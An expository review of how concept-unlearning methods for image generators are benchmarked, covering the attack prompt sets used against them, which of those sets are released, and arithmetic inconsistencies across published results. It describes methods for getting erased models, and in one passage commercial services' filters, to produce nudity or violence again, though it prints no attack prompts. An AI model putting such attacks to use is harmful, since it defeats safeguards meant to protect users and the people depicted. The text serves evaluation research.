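# Reproducibility of unlearning benchmarks for image generators: shared attack prompts and consistent concept sets

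## How concept unlearning in image generators is tested

Concept unlearning, or concept erasure, refers to techniques that stop a trained text-to-image model from depicting a chosen concept, such as nudity, a painter's style, a cartoon character or a real person's face. These models learn from captioned images scraped from the internet, so they learn to draw many things their developers don't want them to draw. An output filter helps, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the filter off, and retraining on cleaned data is expensive. Unlearning instead changes the existing model or its sampling procedure. Researchers usually report its success as a single percentage, the share of prompts that still produce the concept.

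### From a prompt and a seed to a picture

Many published tests use a version of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides it into three parts. A text encoder, typically taken from CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions), turns the prompt into vectors. A network called the U-Net removes noise from a compressed version of the image, called the latent. A decoder then turns the denoised latent into pixels.

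Generation begins with random noise. The random seed is the number that determines this noise, so the same prompt, seed and settings should give the same picture. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise in the latent, and the sampler removes some of it. In fact the U-Net makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided noise = ε(z) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

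Here z is the current latent, c is the encoded prompt, and α, the guidance scale, is a number above 1. The bracketed term is roughly the prompt's contribution to the picture. The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which match each region of the image against the prompt's words.

### Three families of unlearning

Kim and Qi sort the methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing of the weights, and intervention during sampling.

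Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is a fine-tuning method. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes it, ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy so that, on receiving the name of the target concept, it predicts

ε*(z) − η · [ε*(z, c) − ε*(z)]

where ε* is the frozen network and η sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with the sign flipped: ordinary sampling adds the concept's contribution, and ESD trains the network to subtract it. The method needs no training images, only the concept's name. One variant, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' styles. Another, ESD-u, changes the other layers and suits concepts such as nudity that can appear without anyone naming them.

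Different papers run ESD with different settings. For artists' styles, the original paper, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), used 1,000 training iterations at a learning rate of 0.00001. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), which removes concepts one after another, ran ESD for 200 iterations per removal at a learning rate ten times higher. The change may be justified, but a score for one version may not apply to the other.

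Unified Concept Editing (UCE) belongs to the closed-form family. It computes new cross-attention weights in a single least-squares calculation, with no training loop. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains the edit as a substitution: the words for the target concept now produce what the words for some harmless "guide" concept used to produce. In simplified form, UCE picks the weights W that minimise

Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖² + a penalty on other changes

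The first sum runs over target concepts c and their substitutes c*, and the second runs over concepts p that the user wants to keep. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) presents this list of concepts to keep as its main advance over the earlier method TIME, which protected every direction equally. The calculation is also quick. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured about 0.1 minutes for UCE and 106 minutes for ESD on a single graphics card in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*.

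Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) changes the guidance formula during sampling, not the model's weights, to steer each step away from unsafe content. It requires no training beforehand, but anyone with the weights can sample without it.

All of this describes the Stable Diffusion design. Newer Flux models combine text and image without cross-attention (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*), so an edit like UCE's does not transfer directly to them.

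### One test from start to finish

In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested models on Van Gogh's style, including a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4 from which ESD had removed it. They used 50 prompts for paintings in that style, keeping each prompt's original seed and guidance scale. As a detector, they used an image classifier they had trained to distinguish 129 painting styles. For the ESD model with plain prompts, the classifier's first guess was Van Gogh for one of the 50 pictures (2%).

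They then repeated the count with attack prompts, which test whether a determined user can still make a model depict a concept that it no longer depicts when asked plainly. The figure rose to 32%, or 16 in 50.

That figure is the attack success rate:

ASR = (1/n) Σ 1[s(xᵢ) > τ]

For each of the n images xᵢ, the detector returns a score s(xᵢ), and the term in brackets is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A lower ASR means more robust unlearning. Confusingly, Kim and Qi call the same kind of average the "erasure success rate", as do Xie and colleagues, although a *lower* value means more successful erasure. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports ASR alongside "unlearning accuracy", the share of unsafe prompts with no detection, for which higher is better.

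The formula is objective only once someone has fixed six things it leaves open: the number of images, the prompts, the seeds, the number of images per prompt, the detector and the threshold.

A test's margin of error depends on the number of images. If the true rate is 30% and the images are independent draws, a test with 50 images has a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. Moon and colleagues wrote 10,000 prompts per concept, and testing one image for each prompt reduces the margin to under one point.

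The choice of prompts affects results even when two papers use the same attack. Zhang and colleagues count prompts that succeed without any attack toward their attack success rate (ASR). On the Van Gogh test, the ASR under their attack was 94% for UCE and 32% for ESD. With the plain prompts alone, it was 62% for UCE and 2% for ESD. The attack added 32 points for UCE and 30 for ESD, so almost all of the gap between the two methods was present without it.

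The number of seeds and images per prompt can change the reported success rate. Suppose each image has a one-in-ten chance of showing the target concept. A lab that generates one image per prompt will report about 10%. A lab that generates ten images per prompt, each with a different seed, and counts the prompt as a success if any image shows the concept will report about 65%, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

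The detector varies with the concept. Zhang and colleagues used NudeNet for nudity, a classifier called Q16 for other harmful content, and separate classifiers for styles and objects. Any detector errors affect the ASR. The threshold can matter just as much. In the Van Gogh test, the researchers also tried a looser rule that counted a picture if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions. This change alone raised ESD's score on plain prompts from 2% to 16%, and its score under attack from 32% to 76%.

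When a search procedure produces the attack prompts, the ASR also depends on how many queries the search is allowed, and a small budget can make unlearning look more effective than it is. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) tested attacks targeting sexual content on three unlearned models, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries and five random seeds for each budget. At 100 queries, the ASR was 0% for all three models. At 10,000, it was 8% for ESD, 65% for UCE and 60% for TraSCE, a method that works during sampling, and it was still rising for all three. The most successful seeds reached 80% for UCE and TraSCE.

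### Two labs, one model

Two labs can test the same model correctly, with the same detector and threshold, and still report different attack success rates (ASRs) because their mixes of prompts differ. Suppose a model that has unlearned a concept still depicts it 5% of the time when prompts name it plainly and 50% of the time when they describe it indirectly. Lab A uses 80 plain prompts and 20 indirect ones, counts 4 and 10 successes respectively, and reports an ASR of 14%. Lab B uses 20 plain prompts and 80 indirect ones, counts 1 and 40, and reports 41%.

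Now add model Y, which depicts the concept for 20% of plain prompts and 25% of roundabout ones.

| | Lab A (80 plain, 20 roundabout) | Lab B (20 plain, 80 roundabout) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 14% | 41% |
| Model Y | 21% | 24% |

Lab A finds X more robust than Y, but Lab B finds the opposite. A reader who compares X's score in Lab A's paper (14%) with Y's in Lab B's (24%) will wrongly conclude that X is much more robust. Tables that copy scores from earlier papers can lead readers into this error.

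In tests of real models, the choice of prompts can change both the scores and the ranking of unlearning methods. Moon and colleagues ran the same seven methods on two sets of prompts for unsafe content. One was I2P, a widely used set written by real users, and the other was a larger set they generated with a language model. Neither set consists of attack prompts, so the measure is the proportion of images that contain the concept. For the unmodified Stable Diffusion, the proportion was 0.339 on I2P and 0.647 on the new prompts. SLD had the lowest proportion of the seven on I2P (0.160) but came third on the new set (0.339). Selective Amnesia (SA), a fine-tuning method, moved from fifth place to second. UCE was last on both sets, scoring slightly worse than the unmodified model on I2P (0.356) and slightly better on the new prompts (0.603). Some of the methods in the middle scored so close together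 that their order means little, but the difference in overall level between the two sets is much too large to dismiss that way.

### Why image quality and retention count too

A model that outputs only noise has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR does not show that a model can still produce usable images. In the benchmark of Moon and colleagues, SA scored slightly better than ESD on unsafe content, with a target proportion of 0.327 against 0.343, but its images were far worse by the usual measure of quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

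To compute FID, researchers run generated and real images through an image-recognition network, summarise each set by the average and spread of the network's outputs, and measure the distance between the two summaries. Lower scores are better, and small samples inflate the score. Moon and colleagues took 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, without regard to the target concepts, and generated images from them. The unmodified model scored 13.2, ESD 15.7 and SA 53.4. SA's slightly lower target proportion came with damage to images that had nothing to do with unsafe content.

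FID does not measure whether a picture matches its prompt, so most papers use the CLIP score for that. It measures how similar CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt are, and its interpretation depends on which prompts are used. On ordinary captions, a high score means the model still draws what the user asked for. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* treats a low score as success on prompts that name the target concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) also uses the score to check attacks. It counts an attack only if the output matches the target prompt closely enough, because a picture could otherwise trigger the detector without showing the concept.

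Both measures are averages over general prompts, so neither will show that a model has lost one particular concept close to the target. Tests therefore also include retained concepts, which the model should still depict. After removing Pikachu, Moon and colleagues prompted each model ten times with "a photo of banana". The unmodified model produced a recognisable banana in 8 of 10 pictures, UCE in 6, ESD in 2 and Receler, a fine-tuning method that adds a small erasing module, in 1. The drop apparently occurred because bananas, like Pikachu, are yellow.

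*UNLEARNCANVAS* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to check whether removing one concept has damaged others. After Van Gogh's style is removed, a test can check whether the model still generates other styles (retention within the domain) or objects such as dogs and horses (retention across domains). The paper's dataset contains 60 styles and 20 objects so that a test can check both. Its review of earlier work found seven papers that tested style removal, none of which quantified retention.

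### Repeating, confirming and comparing

People who ask whether an unlearning result is reproducible may want any of three things, and each requires different materials.

Repeating a result means rerunning the test with the same weights, prompts, seeds, sampler settings, detector and threshold. The score should match the original, apart from small numerical differences between machines. If it does not, either the published description left something out or somebody made an error. Repeating a result requires the actual list of prompts, not just a description of how the researchers made them, because a random search can produce a different list each time.

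Confirming a result means testing the same claim with new materials, such as fresh prompts for the same concept. The number may differ, but the conclusion should hold, for instance that a method removes most depictions of nudity. A result can pass the first check and fail this one. Lab A could get 14% every time it runs its hundred prompts and still be wrong about how model X handles indirect requests.

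A fair comparison tests several methods with the same evaluation protocol, even if the protocol is new. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, argue that papers differ in datasets, metrics and method settings all at once, so nobody can tell which difference caused a gap in scores. Their software runs the methods on the same base model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, except for SLD, which uses its own safety-tuned variant. For attack prompts, "the same test" could mean either using the same prompts on every model or putting the same effort into attacking each one.

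Failing at one of these aims can also undermine another. In the study with the Van Gogh prompts, Zhang and colleagues included only methods with public code and results they could reproduce. UCE's published uses include removing unsafe concepts as well as styles, but they could not replicate its results on unsafe concepts, so they tested it only on style and left it out of their comparison for nudity, violence and illegal activity.

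## Which attack prompts other researchers can obtain

Repeating an attack result requires the exact prompts behind it. Prompt lists for the best-known attacks on unlearned image generators are now online, but two of them appeared more than six months after the papers that introduced the attacks, and they cover only part of what those papers tested. In the meantime, other researchers built substitutes and reported results under the original names. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) notes that safety research on image generators often relies on public datasets for both training and evaluation, so such gaps can affect many papers.

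### The sets and their sizes

*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) tests its sampling-time method, TraSCE, on five sets of nudity prompts and one set of violence prompts. Its appendix is a good starting point because it gives the size of each attack set.

| Set | What it holds | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | Ordinary prompts by real users | 4,703, of which 854 concern nudity | Public |
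| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | Attack prompts in three lengths | 285 (3 × 95) | Hugging Face, after login and acceptance of conditions |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | Attack prompts in three strengths | 750 (3 × 250) | No address in Jain and colleagues |
| MMA-Diffusion | Attack prompts made without access to the target model's weights | 1,000 | Public, on Hugging Face |
| P4D | Attack prompts made with full access to the target model | 151 | Hugging Face, for research only |
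| UnlearnDiffAtk, nudity | Source prompts or attack prompts (accounts differ) | 142 or 143 | Public, on GitHub |

Hugging Face and GitHub are websites where researchers share datasets, models and code. Zhang, Jia and colleagues introduced the UnlearnDiffAtk attack in *To Generate or Not?* and ran it on the Van Gogh prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk's nudity prompts are a separate list.

### Different lists from one source

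I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) covers subjects such as hate, violence, self-harm and nudity. Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk all take their source prompts for nudity from I2P, but each uses a different selection.

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) kept the 95 I2P prompts with a "percentage of nudity" above 50%. For UnlearnDiffAtk, the rule was a nudity score above 0.75 from the detector NudeNet. That left 143 prompts, according to *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used the list to test RECE, a closed-form method built on UCE. The two rules must apply to different quantities, because the higher cut-off left more prompts. The first quantity is probably the share of a prompt's images that contain nudity, and the second is probably the detector's confidence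 score.

Nearly identical selection rules can also produce different lists, so a published rule is a poor substitute for a list of row numbers. In the Hugging Face discussion *eval ds for nsfw-nudity*, nlee-208 described a set of around 130 I2P prompts with a nudity percentage of "50% or over". Ring-A-Bell used "over 50%" and has 95 prompts. If about 35 prompts are at exactly 50%, the difference in wording would explain the whole gap.

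*Prompting4Debugging* (2023), which introduced the P4D attack, began with all 854 nudity prompts and generated three images for each. It kept a prompt if the unmodified model produced nudity at least once and the model under test never did. This gave a separate list of source prompts for each model: 361 for ESD, 204 for the strongest setting of SLD, 112 for the next strongest, and 209 for negative prompting, in which the sampler steers away from a list of unwanted words. Anyone rebuilding these lists would need the same seeds and detector, because the filter works on the generated images.

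This filter also changes what the success rate measures. P4D discards every source prompt that defeats the model without an attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues count such prompts as successes for UnlearnDiffAtk. Two equally strong attacks could therefore have quite different success rates on the same 854 prompts.

### What the authors released

Ring-A-Bell's search starts from random text, so other researchers need the original prompt file to repeat the attack exactly. The paper first appeared in October 2023. One author's Hugging Face profile lists a 285-row nudity dataset, last updated on 14 May 2024. Users must log in and accept conditions on the dataset page, Hugging Face's *RingABell Nudity*, before they can open the files.

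The 285 rows match three lists of 95, one each for prompts of 77, 38 and 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Jain and colleagues report that each list comes with an evaluation seed. With these files a lab can repeat the paper's comparison of prompt lengths, in which the attack success rate (ASR) against ESD was 20% for the longest prompts and 36% for the shortest. "Tested on Ring-A-Bell" is therefore an incomplete description without the prompt length.

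The download does not cover everything in the Ring-A-Bell paper, though. The paper's "Union" test uses three attack prompts with different settings for each source prompt and counts a success if any of the three works. For nudity, only one of the three settings matches a public list. The other two use 77-token prompts with the concept added at lower strength, and the 285 rows do not include them. The Union figure for ESD, 56%, therefore can't be reproduced from the public file. Neither can the paper's tests on commercial image services, for which the researchers edited the prompts to get past each service's filters.

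The violence prompts are harder to obtain. The author's Hugging Face profile lists only the nudity dataset. Jain and colleagues used 750 violence prompts but don't link to them, though they link to public copies of the other attack sets.

Results on the violence set also depend on how successes are counted. Its 750 attack prompts come from 250 source prompts, and the Union rule counts a source prompt as one success if any of its three versions works. Under that rule, ESD's ASR is 86%. The separate rates for the three settings are 52%, 59% and 54%, so a lab that scored all 750 prompts individually would report about 55%. Both figures correctly describe the same attack on the same model, but a reader who saw only "Ring-A-Bell, violence" could not tell which rule the lab had used.

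P4D followed a similar timetable. The paper appeared in September 2023, and Papers with Code's *P4D prompts* (2024) dates the prompt dataset to 27 May 2024. The official code is also public, under the permissive MIT licence according to Ecosyste.ms' *joycenerd / P4D*, so other labs can download the existing prompts or run the attack themselves.

The 151 prompts in the download must be a selection, because the two variants of the attack together defeated ESD, just one of four models, on 67% of the 361 source prompts, or about 240. The selection method is less clear. Jain and colleagues describe the prompts as the product of an attack on ESD and SLD, but in the dataset's description they are "universal" and not specific to any one model. In Jain and colleagues' test, ESD depicted nudity for only 9% of them. That is oddly low for prompts optimised against ESD, though the copy of ESD tested may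 have differed from the one attacked.

Even the file's location is a little uncertain. Jain and colleagues link to an account called joycenerd, but a listing on AlphaNeural gives the same description under an account called zhiyichin. The account was most likely renamed, but readers can't tell from the names whether the two addresses have always delivered the same prompts.

Papers disagree about what the UnlearnDiffAtk prompt file contains. Jain and colleagues list it as 142 attack prompts already optimised by an attack with full access to the model. Gong and colleagues describe the prompts as "selected from I2P", which would mean the attack has not yet changed them. If Gong and colleagues are right, the UnlearnDiffAtk column in Jain and colleagues' results shows how models respond to ordinary requests, with no attack. ESD's figures fit that reading, at 15% in Jain and colleagues' table and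 66% in that of Gong and colleagues, who ran the attack. The two tests may differ in other ways, so the gap is not proof, but it is unsafe to compare the two columns directly.

### Checking the counts

Readers can often work out from a published percentage how many prompts a lab actually used. With 142 prompts, the only possible rates are multiples of 1/142, or about 0.70%. Any other rate must come from a list of a different size, unless the table contains a misprint or an average over several runs.

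Gong and colleagues say they used 143 prompts, but every rate in their table of attack results is a multiple of 1/142, so the list must contain 142. For example, ESD's 66.20% under UnlearnDiffAtk is 94 out of 142, whereas the nearest possible values with 143 prompts are 65.73% and 66.43%. Perhaps someone counted the lines of the file, including a header row. The error makes almost no difference to the results.

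The same arithmetic suggests inconsistent prompt counts in Jain and colleagues' results for P4D. Their table compares 16 unlearning methods and settings with unmodified Stable Diffusion, supposedly on the same 151 prompts. The rates for ESD, SLD, TraSCE and several others fit 151 prompts, but those for UCE, RECE, SAFREE, MACE and AGE fit 147, and Receler's fits 144.

| Method | Reported ASR on P4D | Matching fraction |
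|---|---|---|
| ESD | 9.27% | 14 of 151 |
| TraSCE | 3.97% | 6 of 151 |
| MACE | 2.72% | 4 of 147 |
| UCE | 29.93% | 44 of 147 |
| Receler | 10.42% | 15 of 144 |
| Negative prompting | 24.00% | 36 of 150 |

When the rates are this low, four missing prompts can change which method ranks higher. MACE had 4 successful attacks and TraSCE had 6, but if three of the four missing prompts had also succeeded, MACE would have 7 in 151, or 4.6%, and would fall behind TraSCE. The percentages can't show whether the file changed between runs or a script skipped some prompts.

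For negative prompting, the rates fit 999 prompts for MMA-Diffusion, 150 for P4D and 141 for UnlearnDiffAtk, each exactly one short of the full list. A script that drops the first line of every file would do this. The missing prompts barely affect accuracy. But if prompts can be dropped from lists with public addresses and published sizes, the same may well happen with lists that nobody else can open, and no reader would be able to check.

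### The substituted Ring-A-Bell and P4D sets

The clearest case of missing materials involves RECE and SAFREE, a method that filters the prompt and adjusts the sampling process. According to Jain and colleagues, the Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompt sets in both papers "are not the original versions" because the originals were not available when those papers came out.

Gong and colleagues compared RECE with other methods under the UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell attacks. They disclosed that, because the original code was not yet public, they used their own re-implementation of Ring-A-Bell and a version of P4D that Zhang and colleagues had written for *To Generate or Not?*. They started from the UnlearnDiffAtk list of nudity prompts. The results for all three attacks are fractions with a denominator of 142, which confirms this.

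Their Ring-A-Bell prompts therefore differ from the public ones in at least two ways. They come from 142 source prompts instead of 95, and a different program generated them. Either change alone would have produced a new list. ESD's ASR was 70% on this substitute list, compared with the 20% to 36% that the original paper reported for the three public lists.

P4D optimises each prompt against a particular model, so the substitution changed the kind of test. Gong and colleagues appear to have run P4D separately against each unlearned model. Their table has no figures for unmodified Stable Diffusion under P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk, although it has them for Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't need access to the target model. Jain and colleagues instead gave every model the same 151 downloaded prompts, so "P4D" in their paper refers to a shared prompt set rather than a model-specific attack.

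The rebuilt attacks don't make Gong and colleagues' own comparison unfair, because the team disclosed the rebuilding and used the same attacks for all the methods. But a figure from their Ring-A-Bell row is misleading if someone copies it into a table of results on the original prompts.

Jain and colleagues' explanation also needs a small correction, because the original prompts were available before either paper came out, unless the files were still private. The Ring-A-Bell file was last updated on 14 May 2024 and the P4D dataset dates from 27 May, while RECE appeared as a preprint in July and SAFREE in October. This doesn't make the substitution careless, since researchers usually finish their experiments well before a paper appears, and RECE's probably came before the release. That explanation is weaker for SAFREE, which appeared nearly five months after the release. The SAFREE team may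 instead have kept an earlier paper's prompts because switching to the originals would have made its figures no longer comparable with that paper's, or with any others based on the substitute.

Once the original prompts were available, Jain and colleagues could reuse some published results. They took the Ring-A-Bell nudity figures for the unmodified model, ESD, SLD, negative prompting and one other method directly from the original paper, because they were using the same prompts and detector rules. They re-ran negative prompting in their own set-up to check that its result held. They could not reproduce SAFREE's full table of results, so they ran the method again and reported their own numbers.

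### Reasons to withhold prompts

The main argument against publishing attack prompts is that people will use them. This worry is strongest for prompts that work on many models, which are also the most useful for a shared test. Ring-A-Bell needs only a text encoder, so its prompts are not tied to one target, and the paper points out that a user could prepare prompts offline and then try them on an online service.

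Their own tests, from 2023, suggest that the danger varies a lot between services. They counted how many tokens they had to adapt, on average, before a prompt produced the target concept on each of four commercial services. On a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL, they had to adapt 1.33 tokens for the nudity prompts and none for the violence prompts. On Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video service Gen-2, the nudity prompts needed between 33 and 45. The original prompts were only 16 tokens long, so the researchers must have largely rewritten or extended them. Someone who downloaded the list could have used it almost unchanged on the first service, but it would have been little help on the other three.

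The prompts also add little for anyone who wants nude images and can run a model at home, because unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 is freely available and will respond to plain requests. They matter mainly to people using a service they can't modify. Jain and colleagues concede that their account of how attacks defeat negative prompting might help an attacker, but they judge the benefit to defenders greater, partly because existing attacks already exploit the weakness. These are reasonable arguments for publishing prompts that target old open models, but they are much weaker for new prompts that still work on a commercial service.

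Explicit content is a separate concern, and far more so for images than for text. The image collection behind NudeNet, the detector in most of these tests, contains more than 700,000 pictures scraped from the internet. Over 120 of them showed identified or known victims of child sexual abuse, according to an investigation by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that 404 Media reported in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the collection. *(Mis)use of nude images in machine learning research*, by Arya, Cintaqia and colleagues, says that researchers usually obtain nude images by scraping the internet or reusing existing datasets.

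This history is a reason to withhold images but not prompts, because a file of prompts contains no photographs of anybody. Without the images, though, other labs can't check whether the detector judged each one correctly unless they regenerate them from the prompts and seeds, which produces new explicit material on their own machines.

### Sharing under conditions

Gated access, used for the Ring-A-Bell nudity file, is the least restrictive compromise. As long as the host keeps the file online and grants access, researchers can repeat the original test and compare new methods on the same prompts. The protection is modest, because a login records who downloaded the file but can't stop that person from passing it on. Licensing can weaken it further. Papers with Code lists the P4D prompts with a note that the dataset is for research only, but under a CC BY 4.0 licence, which permits reuse for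 any purpose with attribution.

With an evaluation server, researchers submit a model and receive its score on prompts that only the server's owner can see. The comparison is fair because every model is tested with the same prompts, detector and seeds, and developers can't train against prompts they have never seen. However, outsiders can't check the prompts for mistakes. The discrepancy over what the UnlearnDiffAtk file contains was noticed because two groups had used the list and described it differently. On a hidden server, a list of ordinary prompts labelled as attacks could go unnoticed for years. The benchmark also lasts only as long as the owner pays for the server, and the owner has to run other people's code, since methods such as SLD and TraSCE change the sampling procedure and produce no new weights to upload.

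A much easier measure is to publish a hash of the prompt file. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. Two labs can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same version, though a hash doesn't give the prompts to anyone who lacks them. With a line such as "P4D, 151 prompts" followed by a hash, readers could check whether the two P4D addresses lead to the same file. A hash would also have shown at once that RECE's Ring-A-Bell prompts were not the later public ones. It can't show that a script skipped four prompts during a run, so papers also need to report the number of prompts scored. An extra blank line at the end of a file also changes the hash, even though the prompts are the same.

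Finally, authors can release the source prompts and seeds but withhold the attack prompts. For attacks built on I2P, this adds almost no risk, because the source prompts are already public and authors need only list their row numbers. Other labs can then repeat the test without an attack to get the same baseline, and run the attack code themselves to see whether the main conclusion holds. They can't reproduce the original attack figure, because a new search finds different prompts. Gong and colleagues were in a similar position with Ring-A-Bell, except that they also lacked the code and started from a different list.

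The seeds are essential here because some test cases differ only by seed. To test whether ESD had removed French horns, P4D inherited a set of ten identical prompts with ten different seeds and expanded it to 305 entries by adding more seeds.

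## Published attack results re-run and recalculated

Once a prompt list is public, other researchers can repeat a published test to check its results. Jain and colleagues re-tested SAFREE, a prompt-filtering method, and could not reproduce all of its published results. Some scores were several times worse, others were better, and one barely changed. Readers can trace part of the mismatch by recalculating from the published percentages alone.

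### Three sets of results for SAFREE

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reported the original figures for Stable Diffusion v1.4 with nudity as the target concept. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses SAFREE as a baseline, reports a third set. Its numbers match neither of the other papers, so they probably come from a separate run.

| Prompt set | Yoon and colleagues | Jain and colleagues | *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting* |
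|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 11.4% | 35.8% (77 tokens), 47.4% (38), 55.8% (16) | 45.3% (16 tokens) |
| P4D | 38.4% | 40.8% | 37.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 58.5% | 36.4% | not listed |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 28.2% | 10.6% | 22.5% |
| I2P | 3.4% | 1.5% | not listed |

The P4D result held up, with all three papers within about three points of each other. On Ring-A-Bell, both later papers found attack success rates (ASRs) three to five times as high as the original. On MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk, though, SAFREE did better in the re-run than in its own paper, so its published numbers are unlikely to have been chosen simply because they were flattering.

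In the tests on painters' styles, the re-run also gave some higher and some lower figures than the original paper. Each team removed the styles of Van Gogh and the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, then asked GPT-4o, a commercial model that can interpret images, to name the artist behind each picture. With SAFREE switched on, GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh in 35% of the pictures in the original paper and 53% in the re-run. For McKernan, the figures were 40% and 10%.

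The change in ranking matters more than any single score. Yoon and colleagues claim that SAFREE has a lower ASR than every other method that needs no training, a group in which they include UCE and RECE. In their table, SAFREE beats UCE on all five prompt sets and RECE on four, and almost ties with RECE on P4D. In Jain and colleagues' table, UCE and RECE both beat SAFREE on every set, so a developer choosing among the three would reach the opposite conclusion. UCE leads SAFREE by only one image on UnlearnDiffAtk, but on MMA-Diffusion the ASR is 13.3% for RECE, 17.7% for UCE and 36.4% for SAFREE.

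The reversal happened mostly because the other methods scored much better in the re-run. The two papers share nine other unlearning methods and settings, and all nine have a lower ASR in the re-run on each of P4D, MMA-Diffusion, UnlearnDiffAtk and I2P. ESD's ASR fell from 87.3% to 12.7% on MMA-Diffusion and from 75.0% to 9.3% on P4D. So the failure to reproduce SAFREE's results is part of a much larger disagreement between two tables that appear to report the same tests.

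### From percentages back to prompts

The first check is whether the labs used the same prompts. The arithmetic that exposed the uneven P4D counts in Jain and colleagues' table can help here. It has a precedent in psychology, the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised to check whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a paper that reports 3.47 contains a mistake somewhere.

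With one image per prompt, an ASR is the number of successful prompts divided by the total number of prompts, n. A reported rate therefore fits a list of n prompts only if some whole number divided by n gives that rate, and only the whole numbers on either side of n times the rate need checking. A rate of 13.38% fits a list of 142 prompts (19/142) but not one of 95, where the nearest possible rates are 12.63% (12/95) and 13.68% (13/95). Some authors cut off extra decimals instead of rounding, so the comparison has to allow for both.

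A match is stronger evidence when the paper reports more decimals. With 142 prompts, only 143 of the 10,001 percentages with two decimals are possible, so an arbitrary number would fit about one time in 70. With one decimal, it would fit about one time in seven. Yoon and colleagues give the equivalent of one decimal, so a single match in their table is weak evidence, but a pattern down a whole column is stronger. The method cannot test their MMA-Diffusion results, because with 1,000 prompts every percentage with one decimal is possible.

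Applied to their Ring-A-Bell column, the check finds two different lists. The paper does not print these fractions, which follow from its percentages.

| Method | Reported ASR | Matching fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 83.1% | 118 of 142 |
| ESD | 52.8% | 75 of 142 |
| UCE | 33.1% | 47 of 142 |
| RECE | 13.4% | 19 of 142 |
| SLD, medium setting | 64.6% | 51 of 79 |
| Selective Amnesia | 32.9% | 26 of 79 |
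| SAFREE | 11.4% | 9 of 79 |
| MACE | 7.6% | 6 of 79 |
| Concept Ablation | 77.3% | no count out of 79, 95 or 142 |

Yoon and colleagues almost certainly copied their figures for the unmodified model, UCE and RECE from Gong and colleagues, who reported 83.10%, 33.10% and 13.38% for the same three models on their substitute list of 142 prompts. The two sets of figures are identical after rounding. Anyone who takes RECE's 13.4% from the SAFREE paper is therefore citing a second-hand result, and the column heading does not show that it was measured without the original Ring-A-Bell prompts.

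The origin of the 79-prompt list is less clear. The public Ring-A-Bell lists have 95 prompts each, and none of the three papers describes a version with 79. Yoon and colleagues also tested two newer generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, with and without SAFREE, and all four Ring-A-Bell results fit 79 prompts (42, 19, 51 and 34 successes). *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) reports Ring-A-Bell rates of 0.658, 0.646 and 0.696, which correspond to 52, 51 and 55 out of 79. A shorter list therefore seems to be in use under the same name. It may be a selection from the public 95 or a different set.

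SAFREE's narrow win over RECE on Ring-A-Bell rests on 9 successful attacks in 79 (11.4%) against 19 in 142 (13.4%). Different teams ran the two tests, using different prompts.

The UnlearnDiffAtk column may have a similar problem. RECE's rate there is 65.5%, far above UCE's 43.0%, although RECE builds on UCE and beats it on the other four sets. Gong and colleagues also report 65.49% for RECE under UnlearnDiffAtk, but they used prompts optimised against RECE itself. The rates for the other methods don't match their table. If Yoon and colleagues copied this one figure, they compared RECE under a model-specific attack with other methods on a fixed list of prompts. The match could be a coincidence, but the reversal between RECE and UCE makes copying more likely.

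The P4D rates for SAFREE, the unmodified model and six others fit the 151 prompts in the public file. SAFREE's 38.4%, for example, is 58 out of 151, and no count out of the 142 prompts that Gong and colleagues used gives that rate. This counts against Jain and colleagues' explanation that the SAFREE paper used a substitute for the original P4D prompts. The three papers' results also agree well, which suggests that they all used the same file.

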